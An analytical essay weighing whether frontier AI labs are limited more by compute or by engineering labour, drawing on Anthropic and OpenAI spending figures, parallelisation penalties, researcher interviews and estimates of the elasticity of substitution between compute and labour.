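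**Low marginal value** is the explanation that fits the record of 2025 and 2026 worst. Anthropic spent $489 million on personnel in the third quarter of 2025, or about $250,000 for each of its roughly 2,000 employees. In the same quarter a year later, it spent about $323,000 per employee on a much larger staff. Stock awards make the figure erratic, and total personnel spending was higher in the second quarter of 2026 than in the third, so the rise may not mean that Anthropic had to offer new engineers more. But if additional engineers were worth little, one would expect falling pay and flat headcount, and there is no sign of either. Low marginal value could still be the right explanation for particular teams, or for Anthropic as a whole in late 2024.

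A lab has reasons to limit how many people know its methods, since any of them might leave for a rival or pass information to a foreign government. Anthropic's growth shows that this concern hasn't kept the whole company small. It may have kept some research teams small, but that can't be seen in company-wide totals, because a lab can hire thousands of people and let only a few hundred see its most valuable results. Senior researchers also move regularly between labs, which suggests that limiting access gives only limited protection. If secrecy is the main obstacle to hiring, AI systems that do engineering work are attractive because they don't resign and join a competitor, though the lab has to stop anyone from stealing the model itself.

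**Good engineers are hard to find.** The long-standing listings at OpenAI, the high pay and Amodei's concern about quality all fit this explanation. Part of the difficulty may be recognising good engineers. An interview is a poor test of whether someone can find the fault in a training run that spans thousands of chips, and a bad hire wastes chips and senior staff's time as well as salary. Having done the work at another lab is evidence that someone can do it, which would help explain why labs pay so much to hire from one another.

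Yet Anthropic added over 3,000 people in a year. Either it found enough suitable people for the pay it was willing to offer, or it lowered its standards, or many of the new staff do work that is easier to find good people for. A shortage of experts probably did more to slow its growth than to cap it.

AI engineers would be worth most under this explanation, which leads to the opposite of Ruthenis's conclusion. If a lab can't find the people it wants, more money won't help, but an AI that could do their work would.

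Each new hire needs chips as well as pay. Anthropic spent about $3.1 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026 (its nine-month total minus the third quarter) and at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use. A new employee who got an average share of that compute would cost about three times their pay.

That average is only a rough guide to any one person's share. Sales staff run no experiments, so the researchers' share must be larger. But some of the compute goes to final training runs that would happen without the new employee. An engineer who keeps chips from sitting idle may also free up more chip time than they use.

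The lab may also give up more than the price of the chips when it uses them for research. In the same six months, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, or almost $7 in sales for each dollar of serving costs. Tom's Hardware notes that the company also reported more demand from customers than its chips could supply. If the next customer would have paid as well as the average one, giving chips to a new researcher would cost the company several times their price in lost sales. A lab might therefore turn down an engineer whose salary it could easily afford.

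The growth figures fit this explanation fairly well. Anthropic's spending on compute for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and its headcount rose more slowly. But revenue also rose sharply, which would have led the company to hire more people under most explanations. If a shortage of chips had been the only limit on hiring, headcount might have kept pace with compute. Its slower growth suggests that finding and training people was also a limit, or that each researcher now needs bigger experiments.

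To the extent that a lab is limited by chips, AI engineers would save it less than their low price suggests. Even free AI labour would save only the pay, which on these averages is about a third of the cost of an employee. The lab would still need chips for the experiments, and more chips to run the AI.

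## More engineers compared with faster and cheaper ones

Ruthenis's hiring argument assumes that an AI engineer is much like one more employee, and in several ways it isn't.

Speed is probably the most important difference. Chan and colleagues estimate that a day of AI research work takes a model about 500,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. In his exchange with Ruthenis, Greenblatt assumed a model that writes 70 tokens a second, which would finish that day's work in two hours. That is about four times as fast as a person during working hours, and a model running around the clock could do twelve days' work in a day. Chan and colleagues based their estimate on how much text models produced on a benchmark, and they allow for it being ten times too high or too low. The model might therefore be anywhere from slower than a person to forty times as fast, and it also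 has to wait for its code to run.

A lab can also run a hundred copies of a model for a single afternoon, which no employer can do with staff. OpenAI reports that by June 2026 the heaviest 1% of its own daily users regularly got more than 60 hours of work a day from Codex, its coding agent, by running many agents at once.

Copies of an AI agent need little onboarding. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that new copies can start with the same training and context, and can share code and experiment logs. Someone still has to write down what the agents need to know, but only once, whereas a senior engineer has to help each new human colleague separately.

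But AI skills are uneven. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people finish in hours or days, yet AI systems sometimes beat experts at predicting which research ideas will work. People on a team can cover for each other's weaknesses, but copies of one model tend to have the same ones. If three reviewers each independently miss a fifth of the bugs, together they miss less than 1%, while three copies that miss the same bugs still miss a fifth.

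### Ten times the staff or ten times the speed

Suppose a lab with 100 engineers can either hire 900 more or have its current engineers work ten times as fast. Both options give it the equivalent of ten times as many engineer hours, but the faster team will usually get more done.

The faster team can do almost anything the larger one can, because each engineer can do ten jobs in a row in the time ten people would need to do them side by side. The larger team often can't match the faster one, because some work has to be done in order. For example, finding the cause of a crash might take ten tests, each chosen using the result of the one before and each needing a day of an engineer's work. An engineer who works ten times as fast finishes in a day. Ten ordinary engineers could save some time by investigating several possible causes at once, but they can't choose the tenth test until they have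 seen the ninth result.

Software managers know a harsher version of this problem as Brooks's law: adding people to a late project makes it later. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, published it in 1975. New people have to learn the system from those already doing the work, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. A team of 100 has 4,950 pairs of people and a team of 1,000 has 499,500, so ten times the staff means about a hundred times as many possible conversations. Managers avoid most of these by dividing up the work, but then two groups may solve the same problem without knowing it, or build parts that don't fit together.

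Economists often use an exponent to summarise the parallelisation penalty, which is the loss in effective labour per person as staff grows. If a lab multiplies its staff by N, its effective labour is multiplied by N^λ, where λ is below 1. Having the same staff work faster avoids this penalty, because the number of people doesn't change.

| Exponent λ | Effect of 10 times the staff | Effect of 50 times the staff |
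|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 5.6 times the labour | 19 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 15 times |
| 0.4 | 2.5 times | 4.8 times |
| 0.3 | 2 times | 3.2 times |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an exponent of 0.75 for research in general, but notes that it may fall as the workforce grows, because the first extra researchers can take the tasks that are easiest to do in parallel. Greenblatt has used 0.4, roughly the harshest penalty he had heard of, which he believed came from studies of software engineering.

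Some estimates show no penalty. Chan and colleagues use an average of 1.4, based on historical data from three areas of AI research. That would mean doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace. They warn that compute was growing quickly over the same period, so research effort may look more productive than it was. I would put little weight on any of these numbers for a lab with thousands of agents, since none of them comes from such a lab.

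A lab can also choose to run fewer AI engineers at a higher speed. Suppose its chips can run either 1,000 copies at normal speed or 100 copies at ten times that speed. With an exponent of 0.7, the 1,000 copies provide 126 units of effective labour (1,000^0.7), while the 100 fast ones provide 251 (10 × 100^0.7). The fast group gets twice as much done with the same number of tokens. The real gain would be smaller, because chips usually produce fewer total tokens when each copy runs faster.

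Faster engineers still have to wait a week for a week-long experiment, and a larger staff may bring a wider range of knowledge and ideas. Estimates of the value of speed vary widely. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which discusses one of Anthropic's 2026 models, Greenblatt guesses that overall AI progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast. He thinks that a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about eight times. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or staff working about forty times as fast if that gain is equivalent to working faster.

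### How much work a lab can absorb

With a fixed exponent, a lab can reach any pace of research by adding enough workers. Even with an exponent of 0.4, a million times the staff would provide about 250 times the labour. Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, finds this implausible. He gives the example of a project to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over.

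Trammell also explains that a second research team that discovers the same algorithm adds almost nothing, unlike a second identical factory, which doubles the output of robots. Extra researchers help only if the lab can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. He calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology", and in his model the effective research effort is the smaller of the raw effort and the amount this technology can handle. If a lab can keep at most 20,000 researchers usefully busy and already has that many, hiring another thousand achieves nothing until it finds better ways to organise them.

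This could matter a lot for AI engineers because there could be so many of them. Chan and colleagues, following a method from Epoch AI, estimate that OpenAI's inference chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. If one researcher's daily work takes 500,000 tokens, that is enough for the work of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that AI systems become as good as experts without costing more to run, and that OpenAI uses all of these chips for research. Twenty million researchers would be 4,000 times a staff of 5,000. That would multiply effective labour by about 330 with an exponent of 0.7 and by about 28 with an exponent of 0.4, or by less if the lab ran out of ways to divide the work.

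There is some direct evidence that automated researchers duplicate work. *AgentRxiv* (2025) compared one automated laboratory with three running in parallel. The three reached the same levels of performance sooner, but they cost $280 in total, compared with $92 for the single laboratory, and some of their work was redundant. This was a small test with early agents, so we can't infer from it where the limit is for a frontier lab in 2026.

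Trammell doesn't claim to know either. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than a shortage of ways to organise them. He also expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, which could in one jump greatly raise the limit on how many can usefully work together, and he cites Anthropic's agent teams as one technology that raises it. After that, if the limit keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, it doesn't slow progress. If it rises somewhat more slowly, progress still accelerates, but less quickly. If it rises more slowly still, automation may bring a faster but steady pace. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

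His argument supports Ruthenis's doubts about adding large numbers of AI engineers. But it also weakens the inference from hiring. A lab may stop hiring because it can't coordinate more people, yet still be able to coordinate many more agents that share code and notes and need no training.

### The slow corporations

Greenblatt and Lifland argue from slower labs to faster ones using three imaginary companies. Each has the same total compute, equivalent to 10 million H100s running for a year, but spreads it over a different length of time.

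| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Today's median at a frontier lab | Today's range | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical lab whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. To them, a year would seem like 50 years, and their chips would seem 50 times slower.

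Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp looks at least as large, so they expect algorithmic progress to be at least ten times as fast at AutomatedCorp as at NormalCorp, and their best guess is twenty times.

The staff grows fivefold in one step and fiftyfold in the other, which is how Greenblatt and Lifland allow for the parallelisation penalty. Fivefold growth with an exponent of 0.7 and fiftyfold growth with an exponent of 0.3 both multiply effective labour by a little over three. AutomatedCorp's staff also work fifty times faster, so it has about 160 times NormalCorp's effective labour, before counting the higher quality of its staff. A guess of twentyfold progress therefore already allows for a large slowdown from other limits, such as compute.

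The objection I find most convincing is that SlowCorp would do badly because of the sudden change in its mix of people and chips. Today's methods developed alongside today's mix, so a company that suddenly had a very different one would flounder. One reader in the discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* calculated that SlowCorp would have 625,000 H100s for each researcher. It also couldn't finish a normal large training run, since those take longer than a week. The fair comparison is with a SlowCorp whose industry had always had so little labour, and the reader had no idea how fast such an industry would progress.

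Greenblatt and Lifland partly answer this by imagining aliens who are 50 times slower than us and have no researchers better than our median. Our labs would look to these aliens much as AutomatedCorp looks to us, so we shouldn't assume that returns to labour run out at exactly our level. This is a fair point against the view that today's labour is special, but it doesn't show how fast the aliens' research would go, so it can't support the tenfold guess.

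Another reader worried that 1,000 research groups might each find the same 20 insights as 49 others, and thought a tenfold speedup more likely than a twentyfold one. Greenblatt replied that even with an exponent of 0.4 on the number of workers, having fifty times as many would be equivalent to making them about five times faster, in addition to the fiftyfold gain in speed itself. Duplicated work would therefore remove much of the gain from adding workers without reducing the gain from making them faster.

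Jonathan Mann argued in a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog that discovery often depends on solving conceptual problems that many people can't easily work on in parallel. Faster thinking should help with these, unless solving them also requires slow experiments. A more serious problem may be that Greenblatt and Lifland assume their AI researchers are diverse enough to find the best ideas. Trammell considers the similarity of today's AI copies a severe limitation, though he expects developers can eventually reduce it.

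### What AI engineers cost to run

Ruthenis also thought that AI engineers would use up chips needed for experiments, and that human brains might do the same work more cheaply. Greenblatt answered with a rough calculation. He imagined managing 50 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of the time, each writing 70 tokens a second for a quarter of the time and otherwise waiting for experiments. At $15 per million tokens, a year would cost:

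50 × 70 × ¼ × 31.5 million seconds × $15 / 1 million ≈ $414,000

He rounded this to $400,000, about the salary of one employee. He used the price Anthropic charged customers, so Anthropic's own cost would have been lower. But he left out the cost of the text the copies read, which can be substantial for agents working with a lot of code.

Another participant asked what would happen if the lab spent the same amount on chips for the agents' experiments. Each copy would get $8,000 a year, or about $1.22 for each hour it spent waiting, roughly the hourly price of renting one H100. The participant doubted that many unreliable researchers with one chip each would use chip time better than a few excellent researchers with tens of thousands of chips.

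Greenblatt replied that he expected labs to spend at least five times as much on experiments as on running the agents. Giving a researcher 2,000 GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour would cost about $35 million a year, so the 50 agents would add only about 1% to that cost. This answers the objection that running the agents would take too much compute away from experiments, but not the objection that 50 agents sharing those 2,000 GPUs would have only 40 each.

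Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, measured on mathematics, science and games of skill. If coding has followed the same trend, Greenblatt's 50 copies would cost about $5,000 a year in late 2026 at their original level of skill.

The labs no longer use models of that level, though. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how the company's researchers use AI. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run agents. According to the investor Tunguz, researchers at the 90th percentile were spending over $7,000 a day, and the median had been $14 in late March. He also reports that the research staff got 3.14 agent-workdays for each eight-hour human workday.

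Dividing $600 by 3.14 gives about $190 per agent-workday. If an agent-workday is eight hours of running time, Greenblatt's 50 copies would do 37.5 agent-workdays a day.

| Basis of the estimate | Cost of 50 agents for a year |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt's figures, January 2025 | about $414,000 |
| The same performance at late-2026 prices | about $5,000 |
| OpenAI's spending per agent-workday, August 2026 | about $2.6 million |

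The last figure is rough, because it combines a median with a ratio for the whole research staff, and OpenAI may not value chip time at customer prices. But it suggests that running agents has become about six times as expensive per hour, even though the same performance now costs far less. Labs have evidently chosen to buy better work rather than save the money. Researchers at the 90th percentile were already spending about as much as Greenblatt's imaginary team would now cost.

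For most researchers, the agents still use only a modest share of the chips. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI had roughly 850,000 H100-equivalents for research and development at the end of 2025, or about 190 for each of the 4,500 people it employed the following March. At $2 an hour each, that many cost $3.3 million a year. The median researcher's agents cost about $220,000 a year, or 7% of that, so they would save as much chip time as they use if they made the researcher's experiments about 7% more efficient. They could plausibly do this by fixing wasteful code. For a researcher at the 90th percentile, the agents cost about three-quarters of the average share, though such heavy users probably have more chips than average.

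Greenblatt's figure of 2,000 GPUs per researcher now looks too high for all but a few people, since at that rate OpenAI's research chips at the end of 2025 would have been enough for only 425 researchers. The rental price also leaves out the sales a lab loses by using GPUs for research instead of serving customers. Those losses may be growing, since Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be rising much faster than the capacity to supply them.

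The median OpenAI researcher's spending on agents rose more than fortyfold in under five months. Another fortyfold rise would bring it to almost $9 million a year, more than twice the cost of that average share of research chips. OpenAI would then have to add chips very quickly or run fewer experiments, which would make Ruthenis's worry about chip time much more serious than it was in January 2025.

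## How experiments use up a lab's compute

A lab's coding agents use chip time that could have gone to experiments or customers. Anthropic told investors in 2026 that it runs its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Tom's Hardware notes that the company doesn't disclose how it divides them among those workloads.

Customers leave if they have to wait, so a lab needs enough chips for its busiest hours. Interrupting a final training run is expensive. Experiments are easiest to postpone, so researchers are probably the first to wait when chips run short.

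A final training run can occupy a large share of a lab's chips for months, even if final runs account for a small share of its yearly compute spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, probably between May and September 2024. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. If it had about 200,000 in the middle of 2024, this run occupied between a fifth and a half of them, though final runs made up only about a tenth of that year's R&D compute spending.

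### Why researchers wait for chips

Suppose a lab sets aside 100,000 chips for experiments. It can run a thousand small tests at once if each needs 100 chips. But if a large test needs 50,000 chips for a month, the lab can run only 24 a year, and most of its researchers will never run one.

The largest experiments grow along with the largest models, which reduces the benefit of buying more chips. If both the fleet and the next model are four times as big, the lab can still run only 24 of these experiments. OpenAI's fleet grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates, while its staff grew about sixfold, so it had roughly three times as many chips per employee. That would have made chips much less scarce if experiments had stayed the same size.

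Keeping expensive chips busy also makes jobs wait longer. In a standard simple queue model, jobs arrive at random, their lengths follow an exponential distribution, and only one can run at a time. If the machine is busy a fraction ρ of the time, the average wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average job length. That is four job lengths when the machine is busy 80% of the time, and nineteen at 95%. Small jobs on a big fleet wait much less, because some chips are always becoming free. Experiments that each need half the fleet fit the simple model better.

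A backlog of experiments doesn't prove that a lab has too few chips. Researchers don't pay for chip time, so they may ask for experiments that are worth less than the chip time costs. A backlog does suggest that the lab could use more chips, but a software team's list of unfinished tasks likewise suggests that the team could use more engineers.

### Spending on compute and staff

The most detailed public figures for OpenAI are from 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference that year. The estimate relies on press reports about documents OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, and so counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024. If research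 spending was actually $1 billion, R&D's share of compute spending would still be 69%, down from 74%.

The estimate for final training runs is less certain. Multiplying Epoch AI's low figures for the GPT-4.5 run's chips, days and price per hour gives about $130 million, and multiplying its high figures gives about $1.2 billion. Both extremes are unlikely, and even the higher one would leave most of the $5 billion for other work.

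| Lab and period | R&D compute | Serving customers | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | about 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least $1.2 billion | $1.0 billion, plus free use | at least 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | $2.4 billion, plus free use | at least 66% |

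The 2025 amounts for OpenAI are rough because they are based on Epoch AI's finding that the company's planned $50 billion of compute spending in 2026 was about three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic's totals come from its own filing, though Tom's Hardware had to estimate part of the split. Press-based estimates have been fairly accurate so far. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic in 2025 add up to $6.8 billion, and Anthropic later disclosed $7.33 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*.

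Neither lab publishes how much compute it uses for experiments alone. Anthropic's R&D figure includes running Claude for its own staff, so some of that compute is a substitute for engineers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading lab in 2027 would devote about 35% of its compute to experiments and 5–10% to running AI researchers.

Whether Anthropic spends more on R&D compute or on staff depends on how one counts stock pay. In the first half of 2026, it recorded almost two dollars of R&D compute costs for each dollar of staff costs. If nearly two-thirds of those staff costs were stock, as in the third quarter, it spent about five times as much on R&D compute as on cash pay. But these figures leave out $23.7 billion of restricted stock that Anthropic has not yet recorded as a cost. Spread over two years, that would add almost $6 billion per half-year and make staff more expensive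 than R&D compute.

Compute costs will probably exceed personnel costs again. Anthropic has $70.7 billion in commitments due in the year to September 2027, almost all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). A year of personnel costs at the third-quarter rate, plus a year of the restricted stock, would be about $19 billion. Both figures include spending outside research, such as chips that will serve customers and employees who work in sales.

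Even if compute's share were large and known with certainty, that wouldn't show that chips are the scarcer input. Consider a lab that spends $6 billion a year on research chips and $3 billion on researchers and engineers. If it has judged both amounts well, one percent more chips would bring twice as much extra progress as one percent more staff, but would also cost twice as much.

Changes in compute's share of spending are just as hard to interpret. A rising share could mean that chips are getting scarcer relative to people, if the two are complements, or more plentiful, if they are substitutes.

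### Why a rich lab can be short of chips

Ruthenis believed that labs could use more chips than they have, and Anthropic's experience supports him. Despite its cash reserves, it didn't have enough chips to meet customer demand. But his argument about hiring, applied to chips, would imply that the labs already have all the chips they can use, because they have vast amounts of money and money buys chips.

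One reason is that labs order most of their capacity long before they need it. Many of Anthropic's contracts require payment whether or not it uses the chips. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* quotes Amodei's warning in early 2026 about ordering too much: if growth came a year late, or was fivefold a year instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt". A careful lab therefore orders less than it would need if everything went well.

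Anthropic also has to compete with larger companies, many of which own data centres and design their own chips. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, citing the prospectus, notes that most of the world's advanced chip manufacturing capacity is in Taiwan, mostly at one company. Bidding more can win a company a bigger share of the existing chips, but it can't quickly increase the supply.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought about $5 billion of short-term compute, which usually costs more per unit. This purchase turned the previous quarter's $974 million operating profit into a loss, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue growth also slowed, so compute may not be the whole explanation.

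Anthropic buys short-term compute at a higher price when demand outruns its capacity. Its chips form one pool, so it could take some from research instead. Paying extra suggests that its managers think the chips in research are worth at least the higher price, which makes these purchases better evidence of scarcity than the size of the compute bill. But the managers may have less choice than this implies, because stopping a large training run halfway is costly and some chips suit one kind of work better than another.

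None of this means that labs have enough engineers. If a lab can hold over $100 billion and still be short of chips, it can also be short of engineers despite its money.

### Five researchers on a 900-fold rise in labour

In March 2024, interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to estimate how much limited compute would hold them back if labour were abundant. The interviewees were to imagine that each employee was replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, a 900-fold rise in labour. In this scenario, compute would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would get additional chips to run the copies.

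| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | Speed-up of AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times over 3 years' worth of progress, 2 to 2.5 over 10, 3 over 30 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times over 5 years' worth |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly much more | 20 times over 60 years' worth |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times over 3 years' worth, 2.5 to 3.3 over 10 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 times over 3 years' worth, 5 to 10 over 10 |

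A 900-fold rise in labour is almost ten doublings, but even in the most optimistic answer, the pace of progress doubles only a little over four times. Most of the researchers named the time needed to run experiments as the main limit. One said there was already a backlog waiting for chips, so more labour wouldn't bring enormous gains.

The researchers disagreed most about how much better a lab could use the chips it has. Researcher 3 thought that dividing resources better between people and teams could make a project 10 to 100 times as fast, but was very uncertain. Researcher 5 put the gain at 5%, and Researcher 4 thought it hardly mattered. One view was that labs already use their chips very efficiently, especially for large experiments. Another was that big organisations waste effort because teams communicate badly and executives can take in only so much information.

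Estimates of the gain from eliminating bugs ranged from 5% to fivefold. Labs try most large experiments at a small scale first, which catches many bugs before they waste much chip time. Eliminating bugs would help small experiments more, because coding time is usually their main constraint. One researcher said that fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a particular purpose) was limited more by talent than by compute.

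A lab can't always replace large experiments with more small ones. One interviewee gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. This method works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a lab that tested it only on small models might have given up on it.

The numbers deserve little weight. Researcher 5's estimates for four sources of improvement multiply to about 1.5, yet the same person expected progress to be three to ten times as fast. The interviewees may have had other gains in mind, or may have been guessing. The interviewers found them through their professional networks and thought them most representative of researchers who expect fast progress, which makes their emphasis on compute somewhat more convincing. But at least one interviewee knew that others saw compute as a bottleneck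 and hoped they were right, because rapid progress from software alone "just sounds terrifying".

A bigger problem is the size of the imagined change. If a bakery with one oven went from three bakers to 2,700, it would need another oven, but that wouldn't tell us whether three bakers had been enough. The scenario also multiplies every kind of research labour, including taste. Nobody asked these five researchers about a tenfold increase in engineering, which is what Ruthenis and Greenblatt disagreed about.

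### Where researchers' time goes

The eight researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 talked much more about engineering. Essentially all of them expected that automating it would substantially speed up AI research. One thought debugging, broadly defined, took about 70% of coding time. Another was less impressed by an AI that could implement sparse attention, because that would save only hours or days in a project lasting months.

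These accounts don't contradict the interviews about compute, because a researcher can spend all her time coding even if her experiments take longer to run than to code. Suppose she spends four days coding an experiment, which then runs for ten days while she codes two others. If coding took no time, her first result would arrive after ten days instead of fourteen, only 1.4 times as fast. She would gain much more if she could also run many experiments at once, but that depends on having enough chips.

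In the full report, *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), Owen lists dividing up compute as one of the researchers' tasks. He also notes that compute bottlenecks make it unclear how much automation would speed up whole projects.

By 2026, Anthropic had made statements supporting both sides. It told investors it was short of compute, but it was referring to customer demand, so this doesn't show how long its researchers wait. It also regards more research labour as vital. As thezvi reads it, the company's prospectus makes AI that improves AI the core of the business plan and claims that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. A lab that expected extra labour to be nearly useless probably wouldn't stake its business on that, although such AI could also help by making better use of scarce chips. Anthropic made both statements while trying to sell shares, so it had reasons to explain its enormous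 compute bill and advertise what its models could do.

### Sutskever's remark and the Superalignment team

The original case for compute also drew on a 2017 remark, attributed to OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, that most progress comes from running big experiments quickly. If so, thousands of AI engineers running small tests would add little.

Some later results fit this view. In 2022, Google's Minerva set a record on a mathematics benchmark by further training a very large existing model with mostly known techniques. Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind released the same year, fits less well. It used about as much training compute as an earlier DeepMind model but performed better because researchers had found a better balance between model size and the amount of data, though they needed many training runs to find it.

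Sutskever's remark is about which experiments matter and doesn't compare chips with engineers. Running a big experiment quickly means splitting it across many machines and keeping them working, which takes a lot of engineering. A lab could agree with him and still conclude that it needed more engineers.

The other example was OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, over four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had been struggling to get compute.

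His complaint is evidence that OpenAI had other valuable uses for its chips, since it would have had little reason to withhold idle ones. But it is also evidence of OpenAI's priorities. If the promise covered only chips already in use, it amounted to at most about 20,000 H100-equivalents, or around 5% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2024. A company can usually find 5% of its chips for work it considers urgent. A shortage on the team building OpenAI's next flagship model would have been much better evidence that the whole company was short of compute.

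## How far engineering work can replace compute

A lab that is short of chips can wait for more, or it can get more research out of the ones it has by writing faster code, planning experiments better and reducing crashes, all of which take labour. If these improvements save a lot of compute, cheap engineering helps even a lab whose chips are all busy. But if engineers soon run out of savings to find, Ruthenis was right that more engineering would add little, even if the labs are still hiring.

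### The CES formula

Economists often model this trade-off with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

F is research effort, K is the compute available for research and L is research labour. σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, which the formula assumes is the same for every mix of the two. ρ is σ rewritten to keep the formula short. If we measure F, K and L relative to today, they all start at 1. The weight γ, which is between 0 and 1, then measures how much compute matters today. Adding 1% more compute raises research effort by about γ percent, and adding 1% more labour raises it by about 1 − γ percent. When σ is exactly 1, ρ is zero and the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). The three labs in the earlier wage example had elasticities of 1, 0.5 and 0.

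Suppose labour grows without limit while compute stays at 1. If σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so the labour term and research effort both grow without limit, and eventually doubling labour almost doubles effort. If σ is 1, effort still grows without limit, but with γ at one half, each doubling of labour raises it by only 41%. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and effort approaches a ceiling of γ^(1/ρ).

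The table gives research effort with γ at one half.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | none |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |

Whether the elasticity of substitution (σ) is above or below 1 is crucial for an intelligence explosion, in which labour might grow ten-thousandfold, but it matters much less for the tenfold increase that Greenblatt and Ruthenis argued about. Ten times the labour roughly triples research effort whether σ is 0.83 or 1, even though only the lower value puts a ceiling on what extra labour can achieve.

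### Estimating the elasticity from what labs buy

Whitfill and Wu tried to infer σ from the labs' choices. Compute has become far cheaper relative to wages, and the labs' response should show how easily compute and employees can replace each other. If the price of compute halves relative to wages, a lab that minimises its costs will want four times as much compute per employee if σ is 2, twice as much if σ is 1, and no more than before if σ is 0.

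They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each for one lab in one year, to which they fitted the equation:

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + a constant for each lab

Here w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. The estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which rises to 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. On this estimate, labour and compute are strong substitutes.

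They then tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments a lab can run near the size of its largest models. This number is xK/T, where T is the compute the lab uses for training and x allows for learning from smaller trials. If a trial a thousandth of the size is just as informative, x is 1,000. This version adds ln T to the equation, and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

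The same purchases can produce both results. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of compute halves, the largest models need eight times as much compute, and a lab now buys eight times as much research compute per employee. Measured in raw compute, this implies an elasticity of 3. But an experiment near the size of the largest models now costs four times as much, and the lab still runs the same number per employee. It hasn't replaced any of these experiments with labour, so the elasticity for them is 0.

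The disagreement is therefore about whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, still consider this unclear and call the 2025 findings inconclusive. If the raw-compute version were right, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ, but it did. This is weak support for the other version, though, because of how Whitfill and Wu measured research compute.

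### Problems with the data

Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. A press report put the ratio of OpenAI's research spending to its training spending in 2024 at 1 to 3, so they assumed that every lab's research compute was always a third of its training compute. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, which makes it hard to estimate how labs trade staff against experiments. They warn that this estimate in particular could be "badly wrong".

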